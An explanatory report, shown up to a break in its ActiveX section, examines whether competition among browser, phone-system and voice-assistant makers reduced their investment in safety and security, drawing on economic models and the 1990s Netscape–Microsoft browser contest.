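# How Competition Between Consumer Technology Platforms Affected Investment in Safety

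## What platform competition and safety investment are

A consumer technology platform is a product that the public uses and that other companies build on, such as a web browser, phone operating system or voice assistant. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lists all three among its "core platform services". Under the Act, a browser lets people reach and interact with web content. An operating system controls a device's basic functions and lets applications run on it. A virtual assistant takes spoken, written or other requests and uses them to reach other services or control connected devices.

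Large technology companies have competed for users since the mid-1990s, and researchers disagree about whether this competition made their products less safe. Anderson (2020), in *Economics*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, argued that companies racing to own a platform neglect security until they have won. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, lists studies of airlines, banks, hotels and legal services which found that more competition was associated with higher quality. The question has come up again now that companies are competing for users of AI assistants.

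### How a free product earns money

In the 1990s people bought browsers or got them bundled with an operating system. Search engines later gave browser makers another source of revenue, because search companies sell advertisements against the words people type and will pay whoever controls the search box. According to *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024), the antitrust case over Google's search business in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, Safari. It paid Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, more than $400 million in 2021, about 80 percent of Mozilla's operating budget. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Gains on US Ruling That Spares Search Deal With Google* (2025) reported that the judge later forbade exclusive contracts but let the payments continue.

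Apple and Google earn money from their phone operating systems in different ways. Apple sells the phone, and its operating system runs only on Apple devices. Google gives Android away. Phone makers can license Google's own apps for Android without a fee, but they must install eleven of them, including the Chrome browser and a search box on the home screen. Google shares search advertising revenue with phone makers and wireless carriers that favour its search engine. Verizon, a large American carrier, received a 40 percent share from 2009 to 2014 and 20 percent for some years afterwards.

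A voice assistant brings in less money directly. Apple runs no advertisements on Siri, its assistant, and one of its senior executives testified that it had no plans to. When Apple passes on a Siri request as a search, the same agreement with Google applies, but about four fifths of the queries on Apple's devices come through Safari. An assistant may still cover its cost by making a phone or speaker more attractive, or by leading people to other things the company sells.

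In all of these businesses, income depends on how many people use the product and how much they use it. Companies record safety work as a cost. A company that gives its browser away cannot charge extra for a safer one, so safety work pays only if it attracts or keeps users, or spares the company a later expense.

### Competition in a market and competition for it

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) gives two reasons why some users are worth more to a platform than the searches they type. One is the network effect, which exists when each user gains as more people adopt the product. The gain can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, through a related market. For example, more people on an operating system attract more software, which attracts more people. Android's app store shows how strong indirect network effects can be. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella,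 testified that an Android phone without the store "is a brick".

A switching cost is whatever a buyer must spend again on moving to another seller, such as money, time or learning. For a browser the cost looks trivial, since a new one is free to download. Still, Jo points out that a person who changes browser may lose connected services and has to move everything else across. Habit matters too. In 2021 and 2022 Mozilla changed the default search engine from Google to Microsoft's Bing for a small sample of Firefox users. Nearly two thirds left the new setting alone, although changing it back cost nothing. (They were the lighter searchers, so Bing gained less than that figure suggests.)

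These two forces lead companies to compete for a whole market at once, which is known as competition "for the market". In ordinary competition, which Klemperer calls competition "in the market", companies win and lose customers period by period and can recover from a bad year. When companies compete for the market, early adoption shapes later adoption, a network that looks likely to win tends to win, and the winner can profit for years from people who find it hard to leave. Companies therefore spend heavily at the start on low prices and introductory offers. Farrell and Klemperer note in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that this competition can be even fiercer than ordinary competition between compatible products.

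The number of companies in a market is a poor guide to the competitive pressure on any one of them. Two companies competing to control a new platform may be under far more pressure than six sharing an old one. The argument that competition crowds out safety depends partly on this, since one of its five premises is that users won early are hard for rivals to win over later.

### What counts as safety investment

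Safety investment is the money, staff and time that a company spends on preventing or repairing harm from its product. It covers several concerns that people often treat as one. For a phone, reliability means that it works when its owner needs to make a call. Security means that an attacker cannot read the messages on it. Privacy also requires the maker not to collect or share personal information without good reason. Physical safety means that the battery does not catch fire. A phone can also harm people other than its owner, for instance when criminals take it over and use it to send spam.

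Engineers and standards bodies treat most of these properties, which include safety, security, reliability and privacy, as distinct. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists reliability and safety as separate attributes of a dependable system, and adds confidentiality when it turns to security. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, likewise has separate entries for reliable, safe, secure and privacy-enhanced AI systems. "Safe" has a fairly narrow meaning in this vocabulary. The definition reproduced in Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework* concerns danger to life, health, property or the environment. In this report, "safety investment" also includes investment in security, reliability and privacy.

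The distinctions matter because a company can do well in one respect and badly in another, and because some security work does little for the user. Anderson cites the complaint that Microsoft put much more effort into protecting premium video from copying in Windows than into protecting its users' credit card numbers. Both would appear in a budget as security, but only work that protects users counts as safety investment.

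Economists call harm to third parties an externality, meaning a side effect that falls on people outside the transaction. In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore compare an insecure computer on the internet with a coal fire, which warms its owner while the neighbours share the smoke. They write that a sensible person might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping her own disk, but would be less inclined to pay it to stop her machine from attacking a rich corporation's website. If buyers will not pay for that protection, sellers have little reason to supply it, whether or not they have competitors.

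Safety investment also differs by when it happens. Before release, a company can design carefully, review its code and test. After release, it can watch for attacks, take reports of flaws and send out repairs, known as patches. Companies need to do both. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) observe in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* that virtually no complex software is released without security flaws, because testing is expensive and cannot reproduce everything that real users and attackers will do. Each company chooses how much of the work to do before release and how much to leave until after.

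When a company leaves a flaw unfixed, the harm may fall on people outside the company. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry malware used that flaw to lock up computers in many countries, including some in English hospitals. The patch did not protect machines that had not received it. A patch also cannot make leaked data private again.

### Crowding out is a comparison

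Competition crowds out safety investment when a company invests less in safety than it would have with weaker rivals. Nobody can observe what it would have invested. Suppose a browser maker with three strong rivals tests a new version for six weeks, then releases it with a serious flaw. If it would have tested for ten weeks against weaker rivals, competition crowded out four weeks of testing. If it would have tested for six weeks anyway, competition crowded out nothing, despite the serious flaw. If it would have tested for only four weeks, competition added two weeks of testing and made the browser safer.

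A bad product in a crowded market is weak evidence that competition made it bad. Anderson recalls that in 2002 the hot topic in security economics was why Windows was so insecure when Microsoft had no real competitor. If Microsoft had faced three equal rivals that year, many people would have blamed competition. Anderson instead traces the insecurity to the race for dominance in the 1990s, when a policy of "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" made commercial sense. If he is right, competition may have contributed to the flaws even though Microsoft had no real rival in 2002. Judging its effect requires knowing what pressure the company faced when it made the decisions that produced them.

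Researchers cannot observe how much a company would have invested in safety under different competition, so they estimate it indirectly. They can follow a company as rivals come and go, or compare similar companies that face different rivals, while accounting for other influences such as the age of the software and the severity of each flaw. This is difficult even with good data. Jo, who studied ten years of browser repairs, wrote that despite Google's strong position in browsers and phone systems, "it seems difficult to prove" that its security was lower than it would have been with more competition.

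The simplest measure of competition is the number of companies. Another is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which adds up the squares of the market shares and runs from near 0, with many small companies, to 1, with a single seller. Four browsers with a quarter of the market each give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. One browser with 70 percent and three with 10 percent each give 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. Both markets have four companies, but the index shows that the second is more concentrated. Neither measure includes how easily users can leave, which is what a company under pressure worries about.

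### Measures of safety investment and what they miss

Companies seldom publish what they spend on safety, and the results are hard to see, so outsiders rely on indirect measures. Anderson and Moore say that even the vendor does not know how secure its software is.

**Patch time** is the number of days between a company learning of a security flaw and releasing the repair. For browsers, it is the best of the substitute measures, because outside organisations record when they report a flaw and browser makers publish the dates of their patches. It leaves out flaws that good design prevented or that nobody has found. Jo's data, like most, also include only flaws that the companies eventually repaired. Patch time also ends at release, when many users are still exposed. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of patching on users' own machines, found that when working attacks on a flaw appeared, the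 median share of vulnerable machines with the patch was at most 14 percent.

**Length of testing** is the measure of safety investment closest to what competition for users might reduce. But companies rarely disclose it, and a week of testing can mean anything from a few people clicking through menus to a large team attacking the product. A release may also be late for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an unfinished feature.

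**Years of updates**, the period for which a company promises to keep fixing a product's software, is easy to compare across phones. But it doesn't measure how prompt or complete the updates are, so a phone with five years of slow, partial updates may be less well protected than one with three years of prompt ones.

**Staff numbers** can be a very misleading measure of investment in safety. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports at Mozilla and found that the number of people contributing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More people working on security may just mean that there is more to fix. Microsoft had more test engineers than software engineers by the early 2000s, according to Anderson, just when people were asking why Windows was so insecure.

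**Rewards for reported flaws**, or bug bounties, are payments to outsiders who find a security flaw and report it privately. Many companies publish their prices. Bounty figures depend on these prices as well as on the flaws in the software. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the top rewards in one of its programmes. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that the programme then received about 13 more flaws a month, or some 37 percent. The evidence that the reward caused the overall rise is not conclusive. Reports of the most valuable flaws clearly went up, though, because experienced hunters turned to harder targets and a few very productive newcomers joined, not because Google's software had suddenly become worse.

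*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Firefox and of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, points out that a count of reported flaws also doesn't reflect how likely anyone else was to find each one. Paying for a report of a flaw that attackers would never have found does little to improve safety.

Companies that offer bounties may even take less care before release. In a mathematical model by Gal-Or and colleagues, a company that can run a worthwhile bounty programme gains less from delaying its product, so it releases the product earlier than it would without the programme. They present this as a result within the model and advise companies to use bounties in addition to their own testing. Still, the result means that a rising bounty budget does not show whether a company is investing more in safety overall or has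 moved some of the work to after the launch.

### The three contests in order

The three contests overlapped, and Google and Apple competed in all of them. The dates for the iPhone, Android and Chrome come from the US District Court for the District of Columbia.

| Year | Contest | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Browsers | Microsoft releases Internet Explorer to compete with Netscape |
| 2007 | Phones | Apple launches the iPhone |
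| 2008 | Phones | Google brings out Android |
| 2008 | Browsers | Google launches Chrome |
| 2011 | Voice assistants | Apple puts Siri on the iPhone |
| 2014 | Voice assistants | Amazon introduces the Echo speaker with its assistant, Alexa |

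## The argument that competition crowds out safety

The argument combines ideas from several economists and security engineers. It has five premises:

1. Hidden quality: buyers cannot judge a product's safety when they choose it.
2. Lasting lead: rivals find it hard to win back the users a company won early.
3. Cost in time: safety work delays the release or takes staff away from features.
4. Repair later: the company can fix faults cheaply after release.
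5. Harm to others: much of the damage falls on people other than the company.

The conclusion is that a company with strong rivals invests less in safety than it would with weak ones.

Competition makes delay more damaging to a company, because a week of testing can lose it more users when a rival is ready to take them. Quality that users can't see, the option to repair software later, and harm that falls on others can exist without rivals. On their own, they might explain why software is unsafe, but not why competition would make it less safe.

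### Hidden quality and reputation

The standard account of hidden quality is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which considers a used-car market where each seller knows whether a car is good or a "lemon", but buyers know only the average quality. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives a simple version with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Buyers who expect an even chance of getting either will pay $2,000, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Once buyers notice that only lemons are on sale, the price drops to $1,000.

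In Akerlof's own example, the market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2. Buyers value that car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price, so nobody buys, and raising the price doesn't help.

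Akerlof's lemons model of the used-car market also applies to software, even though a software company, unlike the owner of a used car, decides how good its product will be. When buyers judge each product by the average for its market, good quality mainly benefits the sellers as a group, so no single seller has much reason to provide it. A browser maker that spent a year making its code harder to attack would mostly improve the reputation of browsers in general. Anderson used the model to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones even where sellers compete.

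Akerlof also listed ways around the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name lets disappointed buyers retaliate by not buying again. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when the threat of losing repeat sales is enough to keep a company honest. Their analysis is the strongest reply to the hidden-quality premise.

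In their model, buyers learn whether a product is good only after buying it. They then tell each other, so a company that cheats loses all its future sales of high-quality goods. The company therefore compares one period of large profits from cheating with smaller profits in every period from honesty. If the interest rate is r, honesty is more profitable as long as the one-period profit from cheating is less than (1 + r)/r times the one-period profit from honesty. At 5 percent a year the multiple is 21, so a company that earns $10 million a year honestly would have to make more than $210 million in a single year of cheating for cheating to be more profitable.

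However, perfect competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, so honest companies have no profit to lose. At that price, Klein and Leffler write, "firms will always cheat consumers". Reputation protects buyers only if the price stays far enough above the costs that a company could recover by leaving the business. The best objection to the argument therefore depends on how hard companies compete and what they compete on. Klein and Leffler think a market can have both free entry and good products, because rivals can spend the extra profit on advertising, shop signs and other things with no resale value, which a company loses if it cheats.

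A free browser doesn't charge users a premium, but the search revenue from each user can serve the same purpose, because the company loses it if the user leaves. Two other points in the paper favour large technology companies. Companies that expect demand to grow need a smaller premium to stay honest, because they have more future sales to lose. A company with many products also has more at stake if buyers who feel cheated by one abandon the whole range.

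The reply is weaker when buyers never find out that a product is unsafe. People learn that a hamburger is bad by eating it, but someone whose phone leaks messages may never know, or may blame the wrong app. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that poorer communication among buyers makes cheating more profitable and raises the price premium needed to prevent it. Buyers also have to leave to punish a company, which is difficult when switching costs are high. Lock-in therefore makes early users more valuable and their threat to leave less credible. A company that expects to go out of business if it loses the race also has little future income to protect.

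### Lasting lead and cost in time

Anderson gave the best-known explanation of why a company might hurry. Besides network effects and switching costs, he pointed to the cost structure of software. The first copy may cost millions and later copies almost nothing, so competition on price alone would push the price towards zero, and companies therefore look for customers who will stay. Anderson cited a result from network economics that a customer base should be worth the total cost to its customers of switching to a competitor. If ten million users would each lose $50 by switching, the customer base is worth $500 million. He concluded that "ship it on Tuesday" was rational in many such markets and that explaining it did not require appealing to Bill Gates's character.

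He also described a way competition can reduce security that has little to do with release dates. A new platform needs other companies to write software for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support. Windows NT did have access controls, which limit what each program may do, but most applications ran with administrator privileges or the equivalent, so the controls often made no difference. On this account, Microsoft would have had a reason to keep security light even if adding it had taken no time. The premise that safety work takes time is therefore too narrow, because safety work can also lose a company the goodwill of developers whom its rivals are trying to attract.

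Economists dispute how long early leads last. An article in Antitrust Chronicle's *Defining Platform Markets* (2023) argued that new companies have often successfully challenged established platforms. Anderson himself mentioned "complexities and controversies" and referred readers to the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. If leads are short, the argument is weaker, because companies gain less from rushing and users can more easily punish a company that let them down.

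It is easier to establish what a company loses by delaying a release. August and Niculescu (2013) list the advantages of releasing software earlier: the product has longer on the market before it becomes outdated, the company may benefit from being first, and users' error reports make bugs cheaper to find and fix. They quote Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, as saying that such reports helped the company remove more than half of all errors in Office XP with one update. The disadvantage is that the product starts out with lower quality.

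But some safety work takes little time. Anderson suggests that if half of a program's serious security bugs were of one common type, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) might remove all the bugs of that type. A company could adopt such a tool without missing its launch date.

Other safety work takes a long time and achieves less than one might hope. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours of testing on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. A defender who tests for ten million hours will find thousands, but has only about a 1 percent chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson's paper gives 10 percent, which doesn't follow from his figures.) If real software is similar, three more months of testing may do little to stop a determined attacker, and a company that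 skips them gives up less safety than it seems to.

### Repair later

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a company that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Waiting gives the company time to remove bugs but postpones sales. The central assumption is that a patch is a fixed cost, because sending it to one more user costs practically nothing once it is written. A patch that costs $1 million to write works out at $10 per user for 100,000 users and 10 cents per user for ten million. A manufacturer that has to repair a physical product, by contrast, pays for each unit it repairs.

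Repairing a program after release costs less per user when a company has more users. A company with a large market therefore has a reason to release earlier, with more bugs, and patch later. In the model, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a comparable maker of physical goods would, but also invests more in repairs after the sale.

Arora and colleagues found that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is apparently because a monopolist charges a high price and so has fewer users over whom to spread the cost of patches. In this model, an earlier release with more bugs can be better for society because people can start using the program sooner.

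An earlier version of the paper, by Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), also covered two competing companies. The company whose product is worth more to customers always releases it earlier than a monopolist would, and with more bugs, but spends more on patching. This supports part of the crowding-out argument, since competition leads to an earlier, lower-quality release. It doesn't show that competition reduces safety investment overall, because some of the work moves to after the release. It also doesn't show that users are worse off, because they get the program sooner and with better support.

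Users benefit from a patch only if they install it in time. August, Dao and Kim cite a 2014 survey in which less than 29 percent of Windows systems were up to date. They also report that 64 percent of the leading samples of attack code in 2014 exploited flaws from 2012 or earlier for which patches were available, and that WannaCry hit more than 200,000 unpatched computers in over 150 countries. A company may spend little on writing a patch even when the flaw is expensive for everyone who hasn't installed it, so the repair-later premise is much more plausible as a description of the company's costs than of society's.

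### Harm to others

Anderson's best evidence on the effect of who bears the loss comes from cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less money on security but used it more effectively, and they had much less fraud.

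The comparison supports the premise that companies neglect losses they do not bear. It also gives a reason not to treat a security budget as a measure of safety. But Anderson attributes the difference to liability rules, not to the number of banks. This is the premise's main weakness in an argument about competition, since a monopolist can ignore harm to other people as easily as a company with five rivals can.

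The share of harm that a company bears also depends on how it delivers its product. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) points out that a company bears more of the cost of defects when it runs the software on its own computers and customers use it over the internet than when customers run the software themselves. Two companies with the same rivals and the same bugs may therefore have quite different incentives to test their software.

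### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company has a product ready that will earn $400 million. Three more months of testing would remove a 20 percent chance of a failure that causes $500 million of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. The company would bear 10 percent of that through compensation and lost customers, so testing would save it $10 million on average. For simplicity, the testing itself costs nothing.

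If the company has a strong rival, delaying the product three months for testing would lose it 15 percent of its earnings, or $60 million, so it ships without testing. If its rivals are all weak, the same delay would lose it 2 percent, or $8 million, so it tests. The product, the risk and the managers are the same in both cases, so competition has crowded out the three months of testing.

In general, the company tests when its share of the expected harm is larger than the earnings it would lose by waiting. It therefore tests only if it bears more than 60 percent of the harm when rivals are strong, or more than 8 percent when they are weak.

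| Share of harm the company bears | Expected saving from testing | With strong rivals | With weak rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $5 million | Ships | Ships |
| 10 percent | $10 million | Ships | Tests |
| 50 percent | $50 million | Ships | Tests |
| 70 percent | $70 million | Tests | Tests |

Competition affects whether a company runs the test only when the company bears between 8 and 60 percent of the harm. A company that bears less than that skips the test whether or not it has strong rivals, and one that bears more runs it either way.

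These results also depend on the argument's other premises. If users could see which product had been through the extra testing, and this won the company more than $50 million in additional sales, it would test despite its strong rival. If safety stayed hidden but a cheap patch could prevent half of the harm after release, testing would prevent only $50 million of expected harm. With a strong rival, the company would then skip the extra testing even if it bore all of that harm, and with weak rivals it would test only if it bore more than 16 percent. At the original 10 percent, it would skip the testing in both cases. Easy repair can therefore make a company less careful before release and also remove the effect of competition on its decision.

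Most of the $60 million is income that moves to another company, along with users who get a similar product there, so it is not a loss to society. Society does lose something from the wait, because some people go without the product for three months and others settle for one they like less. If these losses came to $20 million, society would gain $80 million from a test that the company has good reason to skip. The gain would be smaller if the rival's product were just as dangerous. If harm is proportional to the number of users and 15 percent of them move to the rival, about $15 million of the expected harm moves with them, and the gain falls to $65 million.

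The example also treats the rival's release date as fixed. If both companies tested for three months, neither would lose many users to the other. More elaborate models, such as Jo's for software makers and others for AI developers, let each company's decision depend on what its rivals do.

### Why weak competition is no guarantee

In the example, weak rivals lead to more testing. But a company under little pressure may still choose the wrong level of safety, for a reason Michael Spence (1975) identified. A monopolist that sells one version at one price considers how much an improvement is worth to its marginal buyers, those only just willing to buy, because they limit what it can charge. The best level of safety for society depends on what the improvement is worth to all buyers, and prices don't show how much the keener ones value quality.

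Suppose three people would pay $30, $25 and $20 for a program, and $42, $31 and $21 for a safer version that costs $12 to develop. Extra copies are free to make. The company's most profitable price is $20 for the ordinary version, which brings in $60, and $21 for the safer one, which brings in $63. It will not spend $12 to earn another $3. Yet the improvement is worth $12 + $6 + $1 = $19 to the three buyers together, which is more than it costs to develop, so the company should have made it.

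A company can also spend too much on safety. If the safer version were worth $5 more to the third buyer and nothing more to the other two, the company could charge all three $25 and bring in $75. It would spend $12 on an improvement worth only $5 to its customers, because doing so would bring in another $15.

Sibly (2003), in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency*, argued that earlier versions of Spence's model missed some of its implications because they described buyers' preferences incompletely. The monopolist in *Sell First, Fix Later* errs only by removing too many bugs before release, but that model describes a different decision. Neither model supports a general rule that companies without rivals make products too safe or not safe enough.

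Companies may invest even less in security when the product is free. *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation* (Beil, Kaserman and Ford, 1995) starts from another of Spence's results, that a monopolist supplies too little quality when a regulator sets its price. Browser prices are not regulated, so this is only an analogy, but a company that gives its browser away likewise cannot charge for better security.

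In *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms*, Weyl (2010) extended Spence's reasoning to network effects. In his model, a profit-maximising platform considers the benefits that users bring to its marginal users but neglects the benefits to everyone else. Tan and Wright (2018) later showed that Weyl had misstated his key formulas. Read correctly, they describe a platform's incentive to adjust its prices slightly, and the total distortion can be very different. The underlying idea still holds. As Veiga and Weyl put it, the company caters to the tastes of marginal rather than average users.

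The effect of competition on safety therefore depends partly on which users are most willing to switch. Strong rivals give more users an alternative, and the users most willing to switch have the most influence on what companies offer. Competition could raise security if those users care about it, but could lower it if they care mainly about new features and the users who worry about security never switch. Neither the number of companies nor the HHI shows which users are likely to switch or what they care about.

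### Which premises the argument needs

Crowding out depends most on users being unable to judge how safe a product is, on market leads lasting, and on safety work delaying a company or setting it back in other ways. If safety work did not take time, limit features or upset developers, a company could do it without falling behind. If leads were short, a delay would cost a few months of income rather than years. If users could recognise a safer product and wanted one, strong rivals would give a company more reason to supply it.

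Competition can crowd out safety even if the company bears all the harm. If the delay in the example cost $120 million, the company would ship even if it bore the entire $100 million of expected harm. With less extreme figures, the company's share of the harm often determines whether it ships. Crowding out also doesn't depend on the company being able to repair the product later, since it occurred in the example before patches were included.

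| Premise | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Hidden quality | Users regularly identify the safer product before they choose, and choose it |
| Lasting lead | Early leaders often lose most of their users to newcomers within a few years |
| Cost in time | Companies that do more safety work release as early, and add as many features, as similar companies that do less |
| Repair later | Companies spend more on fixing faults after release than they would have spent on preventing them |
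| Harm to others | Companies pay for most of the damage their products do, through compensation, fines or lost sales |

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion can be false. In the example, a company that bears 5 percent of the harm skips the test whether its rivals are strong or weak, so competition has not crowded out the test. Evidence for the premises therefore cannot replace a direct comparison of companies facing different degrees of competition. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) makes such a comparison using patch times.

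## A lasting lead: browsers from 1995 to 2006

Browser makers competed fiercely for users in the second half of the 1990s. By 2001 Microsoft had won, and for the next three years it had almost no competition. This history only partly fits the idea that companies neglect security because early users are hard for rivals to win back. If that idea were right, Netscape and Microsoft would both have neglected security during the contest, and Microsoft would have had time to fix it afterwards. But Netscape lost its early lead within about three years, and Microsoft went five years after winning without releasing a new version of its browser.

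### How Netscape lost its lead

In October 1994 Mosaic Communications (1994), a six-month-old company that soon renamed itself Netscape, released its first browser online, free for personal use. Netscape (1994) shipped version 1.0 of the browser, called Navigator, that December and charged commercial users $39. By October 1995 people could download a trial version of Navigator 2.0. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, write that three quarters of internet users had adopted Netscape's browser within four months of its launch.

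Microsoft released Internet Explorer in July 1995 and reached version 4.0 by late 1997. Its browser team grew from five or six developers in early 1995 to more than a thousand in 1999, and the company spent over $100 million a year on development. Reviewers thought the third version was much better than the first, and they were about evenly split between the fourth and Netscape Navigator. These details came out in *United States v. Microsoft*, the antitrust case that the US government brought over Microsoft's competition with Netscape and won.

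Microsoft's executives did not expect a good free browser to be enough to overtake Netscape's Navigator. According to the trial judge's findings, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2006) published, they worried that Navigator already had too many users and had become nearly synonymous with the web. James Allchin, a senior executive, wrote to a colleague in January 1997 that "pitting browser against browser is hard" when Netscape had 80 percent of the market. They believed the premise that a lead in users would last.

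Microsoft overcame Netscape's lead by controlling how people obtained a browser. Most people used whichever one came with their computer or internet subscription. Microsoft included Internet Explorer in Windows 95 and forbade PC makers to remove it. It also paid AOL, a large internet provider, for each subscriber AOL moved to software that included Internet Explorer. Netscape had to rely on downloads and mass mailings of disks. People used fewer than 2 percent of disks mailed this way as intended.

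Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 80 percent in January 1996 to 55 percent in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5 percent to 36 percent. The judge accepted that this happened partly because Microsoft had improved Internet Explorer and given it away for free. But he found that the shares would have changed much less if Microsoft had not used its monopoly in PC operating systems to change them.

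Netscape's head start gave it little protection against Microsoft, which could put Internet Explorer on almost every new PC. Microsoft's lead lasted much longer, until Google's Chrome overtook Internet Explorer in about 2012. Users stayed more because of Windows, which few people could easily leave, than because of the browser itself.

### What Microsoft's managers put first

Paul Maritz, a Microsoft senior vice president, called browser share "job #1". In the summer of 1997, some mid-level employees suggested charging for parts of Internet Explorer 4.0, which would have brought in substantial revenue. Senior executives refused because charging would have slowed the browser's spread.

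Maritz also decided to hold back Windows 98 until Internet Explorer 4.0 was ready to be included, although PC makers would miss the Christmas season. Microsoft could accept a delay of months in Windows, which had no strong rival, and it did so to win users for Internet Explorer, which had one. This complicates the premise that safety work takes too much time.

The integration Microsoft was waiting for also made computers less secure. The judge found that Microsoft had mixed browser code into the operating system more than it needed to in order to benefit users. A browser failure was therefore more likely to crash the whole computer, and a virus that arrived through the browser could more easily infect the rest of the system. Even people who had chosen Navigator faced some of these risks, because Windows 98 sometimes opened Internet Explorer anyway.

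This is the clearest link between the contest and weaker security, since the emails record the motive for the design and the harm followed from that design. It is not quite crowding out, because Microsoft spent extra engineering effort on a design that happened to be less safe, rather than skipping a safety measure to save time. Microsoft had this option only because it already had a monopoly in operating systems, which Netscape lacked.

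The emails are weaker evidence of how much managers cared about security in general. Government lawyers gathered them to prove an antitrust case and had little reason to look for messages about testing or patches. The judge credited the rivalry with improving browsers, since Internet Explorer gave Netscape a reason to improve Navigator. But he found that buyers generally lacked the information to judge software by its design and chose it by what it could do, which supports the hidden-quality premise. Competition for such buyers would first improve the features they could see.

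### Netscape's predictable keys

In September 1995 two doctoral students at Berkeley, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, announced that they could break Navigator's encryption. The browser protected credit card numbers with a secret key from a random-number generator. The generator expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long string of random-looking numbers, so anyone who can guess the seed can work out the key. Goldberg and Wagner explained in *Randomness and the Netscape Browser* that Netscape made the seed from only the time of day and two identification numbers that the computer gives to running programs.

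An attacker with an account on the same Unix computer could look up the identification numbers and time the connection to within a second. The attacker then had to guess only the microseconds, which have a million possible values. For each value, the attacker computed the key and the number that the browser would have sent unencrypted at the start of the connection. If that number matched the one actually sent, the key was right. Trying all million values took about 25 seconds on a workstation.

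Without an account, the attacker faced at most 47 unknown bits, or about 140 trillion possible seeds. Trying them all at the same speed would take more than a century. But one of the identification numbers was often 1, and an attacker could estimate the other by sending the computer a misaddressed email and reading the reply. Goldberg and Wagner thought a remote attacker could succeed within minutes. The American version of Navigator was supposed to have 2¹²⁸ possible keys, far too many to try.

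Part of the browser's weakness came from American export rules rather than competition. The rules limited the free international version, which most people used, to 40-bit keys. Volunteers had already broken a 40-bit key in as few as 30 hours by trying every possibility on many machines.

The seed was Netscape's own avoidable mistake. Cryptographers had long known that random numbers must be generated with great care. Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security, an encryption company, said he had offered to review Netscape's security before its first release and that Netscape had declined. In a message that May (1995) quoted on a cryptography mailing list, Jeff Weinstein, who later took over the security code, admitted that he had not thought to examine the part that made the seed.

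All this is consistent with Netscape being in a hurry, though a young company may also fail to see what it is missing. Microsoft had no browser on the market when Netscape turned down the review, so if Netscape was racing, it was trying to establish a lead rather than defend one against Microsoft.

Netscape repaired the flaw quickly once it was public. In Weinstein (1995), *Security Update news release*, the company promised a trial version of the repair for 27 September, about ten days after the students' discovery. It also hired outside experts and published the repair's code online for anyone to inspect. Goldberg and Wagner still criticized Netscape for keeping the rest of its security code private.

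### Rewards for finding flaws

Two weeks later Netscape offered rewards for flaws in the trial versions of Navigator 2.0. An anonymous critic reproduced the rules in *Bugs Bounty* (1995). The first person to report a severe security flaw would receive $1,000, and anyone who found a less severe one could choose an item from Netscape's shop. People who reported other severe bugs would enter a draw for 50 mugs and 50 polo shirts. Netscape alone decided what counted as severe. The critic calculated that the top reward was worth about sixteen and a half Netscape shares.

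The rewards count against the simplest form of the crowding-out argument, since Netscape added a safety measure while a much richer company was entering its market. But they took Netscape almost no time, because the trial versions were already available for download. They also ended when the final version shipped, just as most users would start to depend on it.

Publicity probably mattered as well. The Berkeley students had just made Netscape's security a public issue, and Netscape wanted businesses to trust its software with payments. An internet provider in Berkeley had even announced its own reward for exposing flaws on 19 September, as sameer (1995), in *Community ConneXion Offers Reward for Exposing Encryption Flaws*, reported. Netscape's vice president of marketing spoke for the new programme. For a few weeks, then, security was not a hidden quality, and a company competing for customers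 had a reason to invest in it. (Netscape's successor revived the idea in 2004, when Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004) announced $500 for each critical flaw.)

### ActiveX and the trusted signature

In 1996 Microsoft began letting web pages run ActiveX controls, small Windows programs that the browser downloaded. A control could do anything other programs on the computer could. The technology writer Simson Garfinkel warned that a control could erase a hard drive.

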